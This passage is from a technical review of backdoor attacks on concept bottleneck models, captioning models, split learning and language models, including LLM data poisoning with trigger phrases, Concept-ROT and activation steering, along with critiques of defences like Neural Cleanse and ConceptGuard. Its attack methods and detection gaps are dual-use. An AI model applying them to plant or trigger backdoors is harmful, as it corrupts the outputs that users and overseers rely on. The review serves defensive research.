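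| Training data | "Cat" missing, clean model | "Cat" missing, CGUB | Something else named instead | CIDEr, clean model | CIDEr, CGUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 4.0% | 34.1% | 31% | 104.8 | 96.6 |
| Flickr30k | 4.0% | 70.5% | 61% | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| COCO | 0.0% | 98.9% | 72% | 137.9 | 118.5 |

The 98.9% therefore measures how often the attack suppressed a word. The model misnamed the cat in about 72% of cases, which is still a strong result for an attacker who does nothing after deployment.

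The attacker does not choose which wrong answer the model gives. Cats often became dogs, and in separate tests women became men or boys and vases became bouquets of flowers. The damage also spread to related, untargeted words. By the same measure, failures on "mouse" rose from 20% to 80% and on "teddy" from 52% to 97%, while "bus" barely changed. A victim who tested such words might notice the problem without testing the model on cats.

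Much of the effect can be lost when the attacker removes the concept layer. In the Flickr8k experiment, the concept route dropped the word "cat" 98.9% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the normal route. Without the agreement term, the normal route dropped it 12.5% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also tried setting the concept values to zero directly, without training the model to do so. This always removed the word "cat", but the CIDEr score fell to 61.8 with five concepts and 40.5 with 20. The trained backdoor removed the word less often but kept the score at 96.6. Write access therefore gave more reliable control over one word, but the captions no longer made sense, which a user would quickly notice.

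The "unseen" in the attack's name applies only to the third step. Shen and colleagues removed cats from the data for that step alone, so the concept layer could still learn from captions about cats. In a simpler version, they kept the target in the training set and replaced its name in the captions with arbitrary words. This suppressed "man" 98% of the time and "dog" and "beach" every time. An attacker who controls the training data could usually add pictures of the target and use this simpler method. CGUB's added complexity is useful mainly when such pictures are unavailable or would arouse suspicion.

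### How attackers could get these powers

Lai and colleagues argue that annotation poisoning is realistic because concept labels often come from public sources, such as medical checklists and biological taxonomies, or from paid workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. But CAT requires more access than one dishonest worker would normally have. The attacker needs the whole training set to choose the trigger, and must change both the concept labels and the class label of each poisoned photograph. If one group of workers describes the birds and another identifies the species, the attacker must compromise both. A contractor who handles all the labelling is a more plausible attacker than a single worker.

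The way the victim combines annotations also matters. If the victim took a majority vote within each species, as Koh and colleagues did, but did so after the poisoning, an injection rate well below 0.5% would have no effect, because an average target species would have more genuine examples than false ones. At 10%, the false examples would be the majority, and the vote would add the trigger to the description of the entire species.

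Altering inputs is easier when the training data comes from the open web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues wrote that this would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public dataset for training language models.

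Souly and colleagues tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but not when trained on 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

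They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

These results make data poisoning look more practical than percentages suggest, but they have limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

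The study also provides little evidence about CAT. Its attacker alters the inputs by putting the trigger phrase in the poisoned documents, and any user can later type that phrase. Web pages do not come with concept annotations, so an attacker who edits them has no direct way to falsify any. It is also not known whether a fixed number of false annotations would be enough for a larger CBM, because Lai and colleagues varied the injection rate on datasets of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together.

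### When another model writes the annotations

Label-free CBMs do not need people to annotate concepts. Another model supplies the concept values, for example by scoring how well each photograph matches the words "red wing". An attacker using CAT therefore has no human annotations to falsify. The attacker could still change the stored scores before training, but this would require access to the victim's files.

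The attacker could also change only the class labels of photographs that already score highly for some concept, as in C² Attack, alter photographs until the scoring model assigns them the trigger concepts, or tamper with the scoring model itself. The first two options start with photographs that contain or produce the trigger, so the attacker already has examples of inputs that might activate the backdoor, although the victim's encoder could score them differently from the model that supplied the annotations. Label-free CBMs push the attacker towards triggers that can appear in an input, but they do not necessarily make backdoors impossible.

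In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-R1 extracted object names from the captions of 118,287 images. The researchers kept the 100 most frequent names as concepts, and CLIP scored each image for each concept. An attacker who edited captions could influence which concepts made the list, but only by making a word common enough to rank in the top 100. The edits would not change CLIP's score for any image.

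Lai and colleagues used a simpler method to fill in missing annotations in LAD, which has concept labels for only 20 images per class. For every other image, they set each concept at random according to its frequency among those 20. Suppose none of the 20 labeled images has any of the trigger's concepts, and an attacker adds the whole trigger to two of them. Each trigger concept would then appear in about 10% of the generated annotations. If the draws are independent, any two trigger concepts would appear together in only about 1%, and all 20 trigger concepts would almost never appear together, so the method would spread individual false values without preserving the trigger pattern.

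### BadBone: a backdoor that also needs the victim

An attacker who controls training may still depend on others later. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies an image model that the victim adapts to a new task. The victim uses visual prompt learning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels, called a prompt, to add to every image. The backdoor is supposed to fire only when an image contains both the victim's prompt and the attacker's trigger, a small white square.

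The attacker cannot influence the victim's prompt, so they have to anticipate it. They first learn their own prompt on data similar to the victim's. Then they keep this prompt fixed and retrain the model on three kinds of images: ones with the trigger and the target label, clean ones from the victim's task, and ones from the model's original training data. They repeat the two stages so that the backdoor fits the kind of prompt the victim is likely to learn.

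On CIFAR-10, the trigger sent 98.66% of images to the target label with a backdoored ResNet50 and 98.92% with a backdoored BiT, compared with about 12% for clean models. With a smaller ResNet, the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time when the victim used a differently shaped prompt. The backdoored ResNet50 was also much more accurate on the victim's task than the clean one (91.04% against 51.58%) because the attacker had trained it on similar images. This higher accuracy could make the model more attractive to a victim.

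The evidence that the backdoor stays dormant without a prompt is weaker. Yang and colleagues added the trigger to ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that the backdoored models assigned the target label to 0.10% of them, the same as clean models. But they also report identical error rates for clean and backdoored models on these photographs, including 24.16% for both versions of ResNet50. Elsewhere they report that the backdoored ResNet50 is about 72% accurate on ImageNet photographs without the trigger, an error rate of about 28%. If both figures were right, adding the trigger would have made the model more accurate, so the published comparison may contain a mistake.

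The test also removed the prompt and replaced the CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet photographs at the same time. Testing CIFAR-10 images with the trigger but without the prompt would show whether the prompt is necessary.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know the victim's task and that the attack may work less well if the victim does not follow the recommended mapping between the model's old and new labels. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone as a laboratory demonstration and reports no known use against deployed systems. The risk is greatest for people who download models from unverified sources.

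The supplier of a concept encoder could exploit a similar dependence. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that makes an image encoder produce similar features for images with a trigger and images of the target class. If a CBM's encoder produced similar concept values for these two groups of images, a label head trained only on clean data would still assign the triggered images to the target class. A frozen encoder therefore protects a victim from the yellow squares in poisoned training photographs only if its supplier has not already planted a backdoor in it.

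## Who can change intermediate values in a running system

Some systems let people change intermediate values as part of normal use. For example, doctors can correct a model's concepts, and companies that train a model together send each other internal vectors. For an attacker in one of these positions, CAT's concept-space success rates may be more relevant than its end-to-end rate. But an attacker who can write concept values has less need for a backdoor, because they may be able to make an untampered model give a wrong answer.

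### Experts who correct concepts

Koh and colleagues designed CBMs so that experts could change the concept values, which they call intervention. In their example, a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an artefact in an x-ray for a bone spur. She corrects the value, and the label head recomputes the arthritis grade. Intervention is a form of write access, limited to the concepts and values that the software lets the expert enter.

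They simulated the radiologist by copying annotated values into the concept layer of a clean model. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the bird model, correcting a single property, such as the wing colour, sometimes changed the predicted species, though a large gain in average accuracy took several corrections.

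The label head processes true and false corrections the same way. Suppose a clinic employee wants a higher arthritis grade so that an insurer will pay for an operation. If she can edit the concepts, she can report bone spurs that the x-ray doesn't show, and a clean model will probably raise the grade, so she doesn't need a backdoor.

The rules Koh and colleagues used for birds would make some triggers impossible to enter:

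- They changed related concepts together. The simulated expert named the wing colour, which settled "red wing" and "black wing" at once. A CAT trigger might need two colours that such a form does not accept together.
- They changed a concept only if the relevant part of the bird was visible in the photograph.
- In sequential and joint models, the label head receives raw scores that can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Koh and colleagues replaced a score with the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept was absent and the 95th if it was present. A user of such a form cannot enter more extreme values, but someone with access to the server's memory could.

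Changing a concept's value also has a predictable effect only if the model uses the concept as its name suggests. When Koh and colleagues gave concept accuracy very little weight in training, replacing the x-ray model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. An attacker who raised the "bone spur" value in that model could not rely on getting a higher grade.

An honest expert could set off a backdoor by accident, but only if the trigger consists of values that are true of the image or that the expert enters by mistake. This is unlikely for a trigger of 20 unrelated concepts. An honest expert could also stop an attack that uses an altered photograph, because each false concept the expert corrects removes part of the trigger.

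### Models in which the concepts do not settle the label

In an ordinary CBM, someone who sets every concept value determines the label. Some newer models also pass the label head additional information about the photograph, so the concept values alone don't determine the label. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when experts correct the concepts in such models.

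One of these designs, the concept embedding model, computes two vectors from the photograph for each concept. One represents the concept as present and the other as absent. The label head receives the mixture

ĉᵢ = pᵢ · cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ) · cᵢ⁻(x),

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that concept i is present. An expert can set pᵢ to 0 or 1. This selects one of the two vectors, but it does not change what either vector contains, so information about the photograph still reaches the label head.

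The extra information is useful when the annotations leave out important concepts. With a random quarter of the bird concepts, an ordinary CBM was 56.5% accurate and a concept embedding model 74.4%. But with noise added to the photographs, the concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate than on clean ones, even after the researchers corrected every concept. The ordinary CBM was then equally accurate on both, because the photograph no longer affected its prediction once every concept was set.

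For an attacker who uses the correction form, this means that setting all the concepts may not be enough. If r(x) stands for the extra information, the condition for success is no longer f(c′) = t but

f(c′, r(x)) = t.

The same concept values could therefore work on one photograph and fail on another.

The extra information gives an attacker who controls training another place to hide a trigger. The label head could learn to respond to a pattern in r(x) while the displayed concepts stayed correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested noise, blurring and similar changes, not deliberate attacks, so their results do not show how well this would work.

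The MixCEM design reduces the extra information about a concept when the model is unsure whether the concept is present. It multiplies that information by 1 − H(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(pᵢ) is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when pᵢ is one half. This helped with noisy photographs, which make the model less certain. It might not stop an attacker whose photograph produces confident predictions.

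### Companies that train a model together

In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same people, such as a bank with a customer's transactions and an insurer with the same customer's claims. Each organisation uses its own encoder to turn its information into a vector, which it sends to a server. The server holds the labels and trains a classifier on the combined vectors. Dividing a network between computers in this way is called split learning.

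The organisations still have to send vectors when the model is in use, because the server cannot make a prediction without them. A dishonest organisation can therefore set its own part of the intermediate layer to any values it likes, but it cannot change the parts that the others supply. The vectors have the same position in the model as a concept layer, although they do not consist of named concepts.

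*ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, distinguishes attacks that alter a participant's data from attacks that alter the vectors the participant sends. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack of the second type. It assumes the attacker has one example of the target class but no access to the server's model or the other labels. The attacker first infers which training examples belong to the target class, then adds a fixed pattern to some of their vectors so that the classifier learns to connect the pattern with the target label. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the same pattern to the vector for any case they want misclassified.

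With two participants and 1% of the training examples poisoned, the average success rate ranged from 92.79% to 100% on six datasets. It fell as the number of participants grew:

| Participants | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.68% | 99.55% | 92.79% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.57% | 84.98% | 80.64% |
| 8 | 94.86% | 65.59% | 59.12% | 62.19% |
| 16 | 87.16% | 23.57% | 37.32% | 36.89% |

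With more participants, each supplies a smaller part of the layer, so the attacker has less influence on the result. Inferring the labels also becomes harder. On CIFAR-10, the share of examples that the attacker correctly identified as the target class fell from 96% with two participants to 65% with 16, so more of the poisoned examples would have had the wrong label.

Even an attacker who controls half the layer needs a well-designed trigger. Bai and colleagues also tried replacing a few values in the vector with a simple fixed pattern. With the same label inference method, this attack succeeded 23.66% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.68% for VILLAIN.

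Triggers in the participant's raw data succeeded 95% to almost 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, the success rate rose from 41.69% for the smallest trigger to 98.66% for the largest. So a participant can plant and use a backdoor in these systems without overwriting the vector. Outsiders who can influence the raw data may be able to set off the backdoor too. For example, a customer who knew the trigger might be able to produce it through a particular series of transactions.

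*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an attack that relies on such data triggers. The participant puts the trigger in its own data and makes the resulting vectors resemble those of the target class. With two participants, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 for randomly chosen classes and reduced ordinary accuracy by 4%. For the best choice of classes, it succeeded 89% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by 5%. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) presents a different attack, also called BadVFL, and reports success rates above 93% on all its datasets.

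*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two ways for a malicious server to plant a backdoor and found split learning highly resistant to both. But if the server computes the final label, its operator can report a different one without a backdoor.

### Language models and the machines that run them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it is running. The operator takes a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept and adds a multiple of it to the current values. If h is the current activation, v the direction and s the strength, the next layer receives

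h + s · v.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can change its intermediate values, but a customer who can only send and receive text cannot. If a provider offered steering controls, its customers could change these values only in the directions and at the strengths the provider allowed. A provider whose language model has a built-in concept layer could offer similar controls, labeled with names people understand.

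Steering could set off a backdoor like Concept-ROT, which fires when the activations match a chosen topic closely enough. If the backdoor measures this match as a · h, steering along v with strength s changes the score by s(a · v). For example, if a prompt scores 3, the backdoor fires at 6, and a · v is 0.5, a strength of 6 would set it off. But the attacker could also ask a question on the topic, which doesn't require access to the activations.

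Steering can also change a clean model's output, but it sometimes makes the text less sensible, as when Shen and colleagues suppressed the word "cat" by setting concept values to zero. A trained backdoor might produce a specific wrong answer while keeping the rest of the text normal. In language models, this is a better reason to combine a backdoor with write access than simply wanting to change the answer.

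An intruder who takes over the machine that runs the model may be able to change any value on it, including the final answer, and would then not need a concept-space backdoor. The backdoor would be more useful to an intruder who controlled only part of the system. For example, a camera might run the concept encoder and send the concept values to a server, which runs the label head. An intruder on the camera could change the concept values but could not directly change the server's answer.

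If models passed internal vectors to one another instead of text, the operator of the first model could write values that the second one uses, much like a participant in vertical federated learning. How much control the operator had would depend on what other information the second model received and whether it checked the vectors.

### Can the attacker do the same to a clean model?

In *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), Liu, Lou and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a trigger in vertical federated learning. They point out that this depends on whether the attacker keeps its access after training. In ordinary federated learning, each participant gets a copy of the whole model and uses it separately, so an attacker who wants to affect other people's copies has to plant a trigger during training. In vertical federated learning, the attacker still supplies part of every prediction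 after training.

The attacker follows the rules throughout training and records only the vectors its own encoder produces. It uses a small set of labelled examples to match groups of these vectors to labels. Once the model is in use, the attacker replaces its vector for a chosen case with one typical of the target class. Sending the average vector for that class was not enough, so the attacker also amplifies it and varies it slightly.

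Liu and colleagues report that this worked 2 to 50 times as well as three attacks with planted triggers across five datasets, and that it remained effective with 32 participants besides the server. An attack that succeeds more than half the time cannot be beaten by a factor of two, so these ratios can only come from settings where the planted triggers did badly. VILLAIN's 23.57% success rate with 16 participants leaves room for such an improvement, but its results with two participants do not.

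The comparison is still strong evidence that write access can make a backdoor unnecessary, even when the attacker controls only part of the layer. It does not prove the same for CBMs, because amplified vectors may contain values that an interface for correcting concepts would reject. However, a CBM's concepts have names, so an attacker can look up what the target class requires instead of inferring it from recorded vectors.

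In the four-concept toy model, an attacker starting from (0,0,0,0) needs two edits either to get the target label from a clean head (c₁ and c₂) or to trigger the backdoor (c₃ and c₄). Of the 16 possible concept vectors, nine do not receive the target label from either the clean or the poisoned head. Across these nine, each route takes 12 edits in total, or 1.33 per vector. Choosing the shorter route for each vector reduces the total to 10, because the backdoor saves one edit each for (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1) and none for the other seven.

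Real models may not be so symmetrical. A backdoor could still help an attacker who has write access if it requires fewer edits, uses concepts that nobody checks, or works within the limits of an interface.

### Does the backdoor take fewer edits?

A useful backdoor should let the attacker change fewer concepts than a clean model would require. Most of CAT's published triggers are not especially small. The one behind the 93.01% result has 20 concepts, and smaller triggers were much less reliable. Lai and colleagues report these concept-space success rates at an injection rate of 10%:

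| Trigger size | CUB, class 0: CAT | CUB, class 0: CAT+ | AwA, class 0: CAT | AwA, class 0: CAT+ | AwA, class 2: CAT | AwA, class 2: CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.55% | 26.65% | 15.18% | 4.29% | 10.35% | 13.46% |
| 5 | 7.15% | 42.45% | 27.67% | 5.39% | 22.03% | 24.31% |
| 8 | 19.17% | 63.72% | 41.17% | 12.02% | 39.67% | 44.93% |

With five concepts, every attack succeeded less than half the time. Whether this is better than what an attacker could do to a clean model depends on how similar the target class is to the original. Changing one or two attributes may be enough to get a crow labelled as a similar black bird, but getting it labelled as an albatross would probably take more.

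For a label head that adds up weighted concepts, like the one Koh and colleagues used for birds, it is easy to estimate the number of edits. Suppose the head scores "crow" higher than the target species by a margin m. Changing concept i from cᵢ to cᵢ′ reduces this margin by

(wₜᵢ − wₛᵢ)(cᵢ′ − cᵢ),

where wₜᵢ and wₛᵢ are the concept's weights for the target and the crow. The attacker makes the most effective changes first and stops when they add up to more than m. If the margin is 5 and the best changes are worth 2.2, 1.9 and 1.4, three edits are enough, because together they are worth 5.5. A third species might then have a higher score than both, in which case the attacker would need more.

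If the clean head correctly recognises the target species from its normal attribute list, an attacker can get that prediction by copying the list. For two species that differ in 12 attributes, this takes at most 12 edits, provided the model has described the original bird correctly. A 20-concept trigger would not reduce the number of edits unless most of its values were already present.

For a head with a hidden layer, such as the one Lai and colleagues used, the effects of separate changes do not add up, so an experimenter would have to search for the smallest successful combination. Adding the most helpful concept at each step gives an upper limit on the number of edits needed, though a smaller combination may exist.

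### Concepts nobody checks and limited forms

A trigger that takes more edits could still be valuable if people are less likely to notice them. Suppose a hospital requires a second doctor to approve changes to "bone spur" or "joint space narrowing", because these have a large effect on the arthritis grade, but not changes to "calcification". An attacker who had trained the head to respond to an unusual calcification value could then activate the backdoor without the second doctor's review.

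This fits CAT better than CAT+, whose trigger values are associated with the target class and so may be the ones a hospital would check. But CAT+ has the highest success rate on CUB, so an attacker may have to choose between a strong trigger and an inconspicuous one.

An unusual trigger can also make the explanation less convincing. If an attacker makes a clean model label a crow as an albatross by copying the albatross's attributes, the list of attributes matches the label but not the photograph. If the attacker uses a CAT trigger, the list may describe a crow with a few odd features, followed by the label "albatross". A reviewer who compares the list with the label but never looks at the photograph is therefore more likely to notice the backdoor than the attack on the clean model.

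A backdoor gives an attacker a clearer advantage when a form lets users change only some concepts. It gives the user a new ability if the trigger involves only those concepts and no permitted change to them would make a clean head predict the target. In the toy model, this happens when the user can change only c₃ and c₄. An attacker could exploit such a form by planting the backdoor before deployment and later entering the trigger as a series of apparently harmless corrections.

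However, the restriction must exclude every concept that can change the answer on its own, because a user who can set even one of them may not need the trigger. The work on vertical federated learning shows that a partial restriction may not protect a clean model either, because a participant who could write only its own part of the layer still changed the predictions.

### The measurement that would settle it

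The deciding comparison is between the number of edits needed to change a clean head's prediction and the size of the trigger. To make it, an experimenter needs a clean CBM and a poisoned one that are otherwise the same. For a limit of k edits, define:

- F(k) as the share of non-target photographs that the clean head can be made to label as the target
- B(k) as the same share for the poisoned head

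The experimenter searches for the best edits in each case and applies the same rules about which concepts and values are allowed. The backdoor's contribution is

B(k) − F(k).

The success rates of CAT and CAT+ are a lower bound on B(k), because both attacks write the same k-concept trigger into every photograph's concept vector, and a search could find edits that work better for particular photographs. Lai and colleagues do not report F(k), so their results do not show how much the backdoor helps someone with write access.

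If the best 20 edits could make a clean head predict the target for 95% of the photographs, the headline rate of 93.01% would be no evidence of an advantage. If five edits worked on a clean head for only 10% of photographs, the 42.45% success rate of the five-concept CAT+ trigger would imply a gain of at least 32 percentage points. Both outcomes are possible, and the result might differ between target species.

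The experiment should also test a fixed set of edits on the clean head, such as the 20 concept values most typical of the target. A fixed trigger saves the attacker from examining each photograph, but a fixed list of the target's attributes may be just as convenient. The comparison matters most for the alternative trigger that Lai and colleagues built from the concepts that most influence the target prediction, because an attacker would want to change the same concepts in a clean model.

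### Does CAT corrupt the explanation?

Lai and colleagues describe their attack as a different kind from those that hide the trigger in pixels. They write, "Concept backdoors corrupt the explanation", and give the example of a model that justifies the label "wolf" by falsely detecting a tree. This would be a serious problem for a CBM, because people use the concept list to judge whether to trust the label.

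In the main experiment, the experimenters supply the false concepts, so it does not show the encoder producing them. The encoder's original list of concepts may have been completely accurate. The experiment does show that the poisoned label head can map an unusual list to the wrong label.

That is still a fault in the explanation, but a different type. The head uses the displayed values to reach its answer, so the list correctly shows what the prediction is based on. But the head has learned a rule no birdwatcher would accept, such as treating a red wing and a hooked beak as proof of an albatross. Someone could find the fault by inspecting the rule, without seeing a photograph.

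The experiment with altered photographs comes closer to supporting the claim, because the encoder itself predicts false concepts. But the image generator could also make a clean CBM predict false concepts, so these predictions are not evidence that poisoning made the encoder misleading.

Poisoned annotations could affect the encoder in joint training. An experimenter could check this by comparing the encoder's concept predictions on unaltered photographs before and after poisoning. The claim would fit much better if the attacker also marked the poisoned photographs with a yellow square, because the model could then produce a false explanation without anyone writing to its concept layer.

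## Stating the threat model and choosing defences

Success rates vary widely between published attacks, partly because the attackers have different kinds of access, which the usual labels don't distinguish. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, uses "gray-box" for every attacker between full access and almost none. One of its examples is an attacker who can add malicious samples to some of the training data but does not control the model or its training. CAT's attacker fits this description with or without write access to the concept layer, so a reader can't tell from the label whether to expect a success rate of 93% or 53%.

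### A statement for each attack

A more useful threat model answers five questions:

- What result does the attacker want, and on whose inputs?
- What can the attacker change before deployment, and how much of it?
- Which parts of the trained model does the attacker have a copy of?
- Can the attacker read or change concept values while the model is running?
- Which inputs can the attacker submit, and what has to stay the same in them?

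In the CAT+ experiment with altered photographs, the attacker wants the model to label photographs of any other species as class 0. They can change the concepts and labels of 10% of the training examples, and they have the trained encoder. They cannot read or change concept values in the running model, but they can submit altered images that still look much like the originals. The main CAT+ experiment needs a different threat model, in which the attacker can overwrite 20 concept values and does not need the encoder.

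Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues group weights and activations as one type of asset, model parameters. A threat model for concept-space backdoors should list them separately, because someone with a copy of the weights may be unable to change activations on the victim's server. It should also mention any concept scores that users can see. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat such explanations as a separate asset because attacks often depend on them.

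| Attack type | Power over training | Encoder knowledge | Action at test time | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept values written directly (CAT+) | Alters concepts and labels of 10% of examples | None needed | Overwrites 20 concept values | 93.01% for class 0; 0.03–95.11% over 50 target classes |
| Altered input (CAT+ with Image2Trigger_c) | The same | Full | Submits an altered photograph | 53.29% for class 0 |
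| Natural concept (C² Attack, Concept-Thresholding Poisoning) | Controls data and training | Full | None, or submits a photograph that contains the concept | 90.0–100% for C² Attack; 83.0–100% for captions with "dog" as the trigger |
| Weight editing (Concept-ROT) | Edits the finished weights | Full | None, or asks a question on the topic | Harmful answers to most computer science prompts in HarmBench |
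| Split learning (VILLAIN) | Alters its own vectors for 1% of examples | Its own encoder only | Adds a pattern to its own vector | 92.79–100% with two participants; 23.57–87.16% with 16 |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable because they refer to different sets of inputs. The CAT+ figures cover all test photographs outside the target class, while the natural-concept figures cover only photographs that score above a threshold, about 1% of the total. At the CAT+ rate, an attacker who could alter each of 1,000 random photographs would get the target label for about 533. A natural-concept backdoor with a 100% success rate would fire on about 10, but the attacker would not have to alter any of them.

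### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a practical risk should report these results:

- **Both success rates.** The concept-space and end-to-end rates should come from the same poisoned model, so that the difference shows how much the encoder hinders the attacker.
- **A clean-model control.** This shows how much of the success rate comes from the backdoor.
- **An unseen encoder.** This shows what an attacker can do without the victim's weights.
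- **Several target classes.** The paper should give the spread as well as the average.
- **False activations.** This is the share of inputs without the trigger that wrongly receive the target label, compared with the same share for a clean model.
- **Repeated training runs.** Otherwise, a reader can't tell a real difference from chance.

None of the papers on CAT, C² Attack or Concept-Thresholding Poisoning reports all six. Two sets of results for CAT show why repeated runs matter. With a trigger of 20 concepts and an injection rate of 5% on CUB, Lai and colleagues report success rates of 35.90% for CAT and 87.51% for CAT+ in their main table, but starting rates of 44.66% and 89.68% in their defence experiment. On AwA, they report 45.37% for CAT+, while *Guarding the Gate* reports 63.81% for the same trigger size and injection rate. Clean accuracy on AwA also differs between the two papers,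 at 84.68% and 90.46%, so chance is probably not the only cause.

Research on defences has similar gaps. Abad and colleagues analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a harder set of photographs. Most tests used simple visible patches and false labels, and almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues also criticise the papers for reporting too little about how defences behave when there is no attack. The missing clean-model control for CAT is a similar gap.

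Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. About 80% of the papers they reviewed provide source code, and they recommend that every paper on a backdoor attack or defence do so.

### Checking the training data

Nearly 60% of the defences in the review work on a finished model and 33% work during training. Less than 5% act before training or combine several stages. For CAT, though, the training data is a good place to start, because the attack's main version pairs photographs with the wrong species, and a bird expert can spot these errors without knowing anything about the trigger.

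At an injection rate of 10%, a random sample of 50 training examples would miss every poisoned one about 0.5% of the time. At 2%, a sample of 150 would miss them all about 5% of the time. At 0.1%, the lowest rate in the C² Attack tests, the expert would need to check about 3,000 examples for the same 5% risk. Checking a random sample does not work against the version of CAT that keeps the correct labels, or when an outside firm trains the model and the victim never sees the data.

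### Why Neural Cleanse missed the target

Neural Cleanse looks for a label with an unusually small pixel pattern. It gives each label an anomaly index, which measures how far the size of the label's pattern is from the median relative to the usual spread. A value above 2 is suspicious.

On a CUB model poisoned with CAT, Lai and colleagues found that the method flagged classes 16 and 44, with indices of 2.244 and 2.602, but missed the real target, class 0, which had an index of 1.038. The published values imply a median pattern size of about 25,051, so the pattern for class 0 was slightly larger than the median. The method did not flag class 2, which had an index of 2.509, presumably because its pattern was unusually large.

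Both flags may be due to chance. The pattern for class 44 was only 1.8% smaller than the median. If the sizes followed a bell curve and one unit of the index were one standard deviation, four or five of 200 clean classes would fall at least two units below the median. Running Neural Cleanse on an unpoisoned model would show whether it flags classes there too, but Lai and colleagues report no such test.

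A search of this type can succeed against the sticker on the stop sign because the network has learned to respond to one fixed pattern. CAT leaves the training photographs unchanged, so nothing in them would train the encoder to connect a pixel pattern with the trigger. To succeed against CAT, the search would have to find a single pattern that pushes 20 concepts to the right values on every kind of bird. That may be no easier than making a clean model misclassify all of them, so the search might find nothing unusual.

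Lai and colleagues also argue that the poisoned examples look like valid rare cases instead of outliers. This cannot explain why Neural Cleanse fails, because that method examines the trained model and does not look for outliers in the training data.

A defender could avoid the encoder by running the same kind of search on the label head alone, looking for the smallest set of concept changes that sends most vectors to each label. This search could still miss a 20-concept trigger if a clean head needs fewer than 20 changes to reach the same label.

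### ConceptGuard and its guarantee

ConceptGuard, the defence in *Guarding the Gate*, splits the trigger between several classifiers:

1. Sort the concepts into clusters according to how similar their names or descriptions are.
2. Train a separate classifier on the concepts in each cluster.
3. Let the classifiers vote on the label. If there is a tie, choose the label with the lower number.

With four clusters, each classifier receives on average five of the concepts in a 20-concept trigger, and small triggers tend to work less well. Lai and colleagues present the same method as a prototype clustering ensemble, with identical results for three to six clusters on CUB. The table gives concept-space success rates at an injection rate of 5%.

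| Dataset and attack | No defence | 3 clusters | 4 clusters | 5 clusters | 6 clusters | 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CAT | 44.66% | 30.78% | 11.55% | 25.95% | 23.84% | 10.22% |
| CUB, CAT+ | 89.68% | 42.75% | 17.16% | 16.64% | 20.12% | 19.33% |
| AwA, CAT | 48.24% | 28.84% | 48.77% | 10.54% | 13.68% | 3.73% |
| AwA, CAT+ | 63.81% | 57.56% | 5.36% | 67.54% | 9.24% | 5.15% |

At best, the defence cut the success rate of CAT+ on CUB from 89.68% to 16.64%. It barely reduced accuracy. With four clusters, a model poisoned with CAT+ was 78.56% accurate on clean CUB photographs, against 78.66% without the defence. But on AwA, four clusters gave no protection against CAT and five gave none against CAT+, and a defender has to choose the number of clusters without knowing which attack to expect. Ten clusters did well in all four rows, but the computation required grows roughly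 in proportion to the number of clusters.

The voting rule may even have helped the attacker. If these experiments used class 0 as the target, as most CAT experiments did, the target won every tie.

ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let N₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and N₂ the number for its closest rival. Each trigger concept is in only one cluster, so it can change at most one classifier's vote. A changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the rival, which reduces the lead by two. Ignoring ties, the prediction therefore stays the same if the trigger size is at most

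(N₁ − N₂) / 2.

With four clusters the lead is at most four votes, so the guarantee covers at most two trigger concepts. With six clusters it covers at most three. The tie-breaking rule lowers both limits by one for every label except the lowest-numbered one. The triggers in the experiments had 20 concepts on CUB and 17 on AwA, far above these limits, so the guarantee does not explain the reductions in the table.

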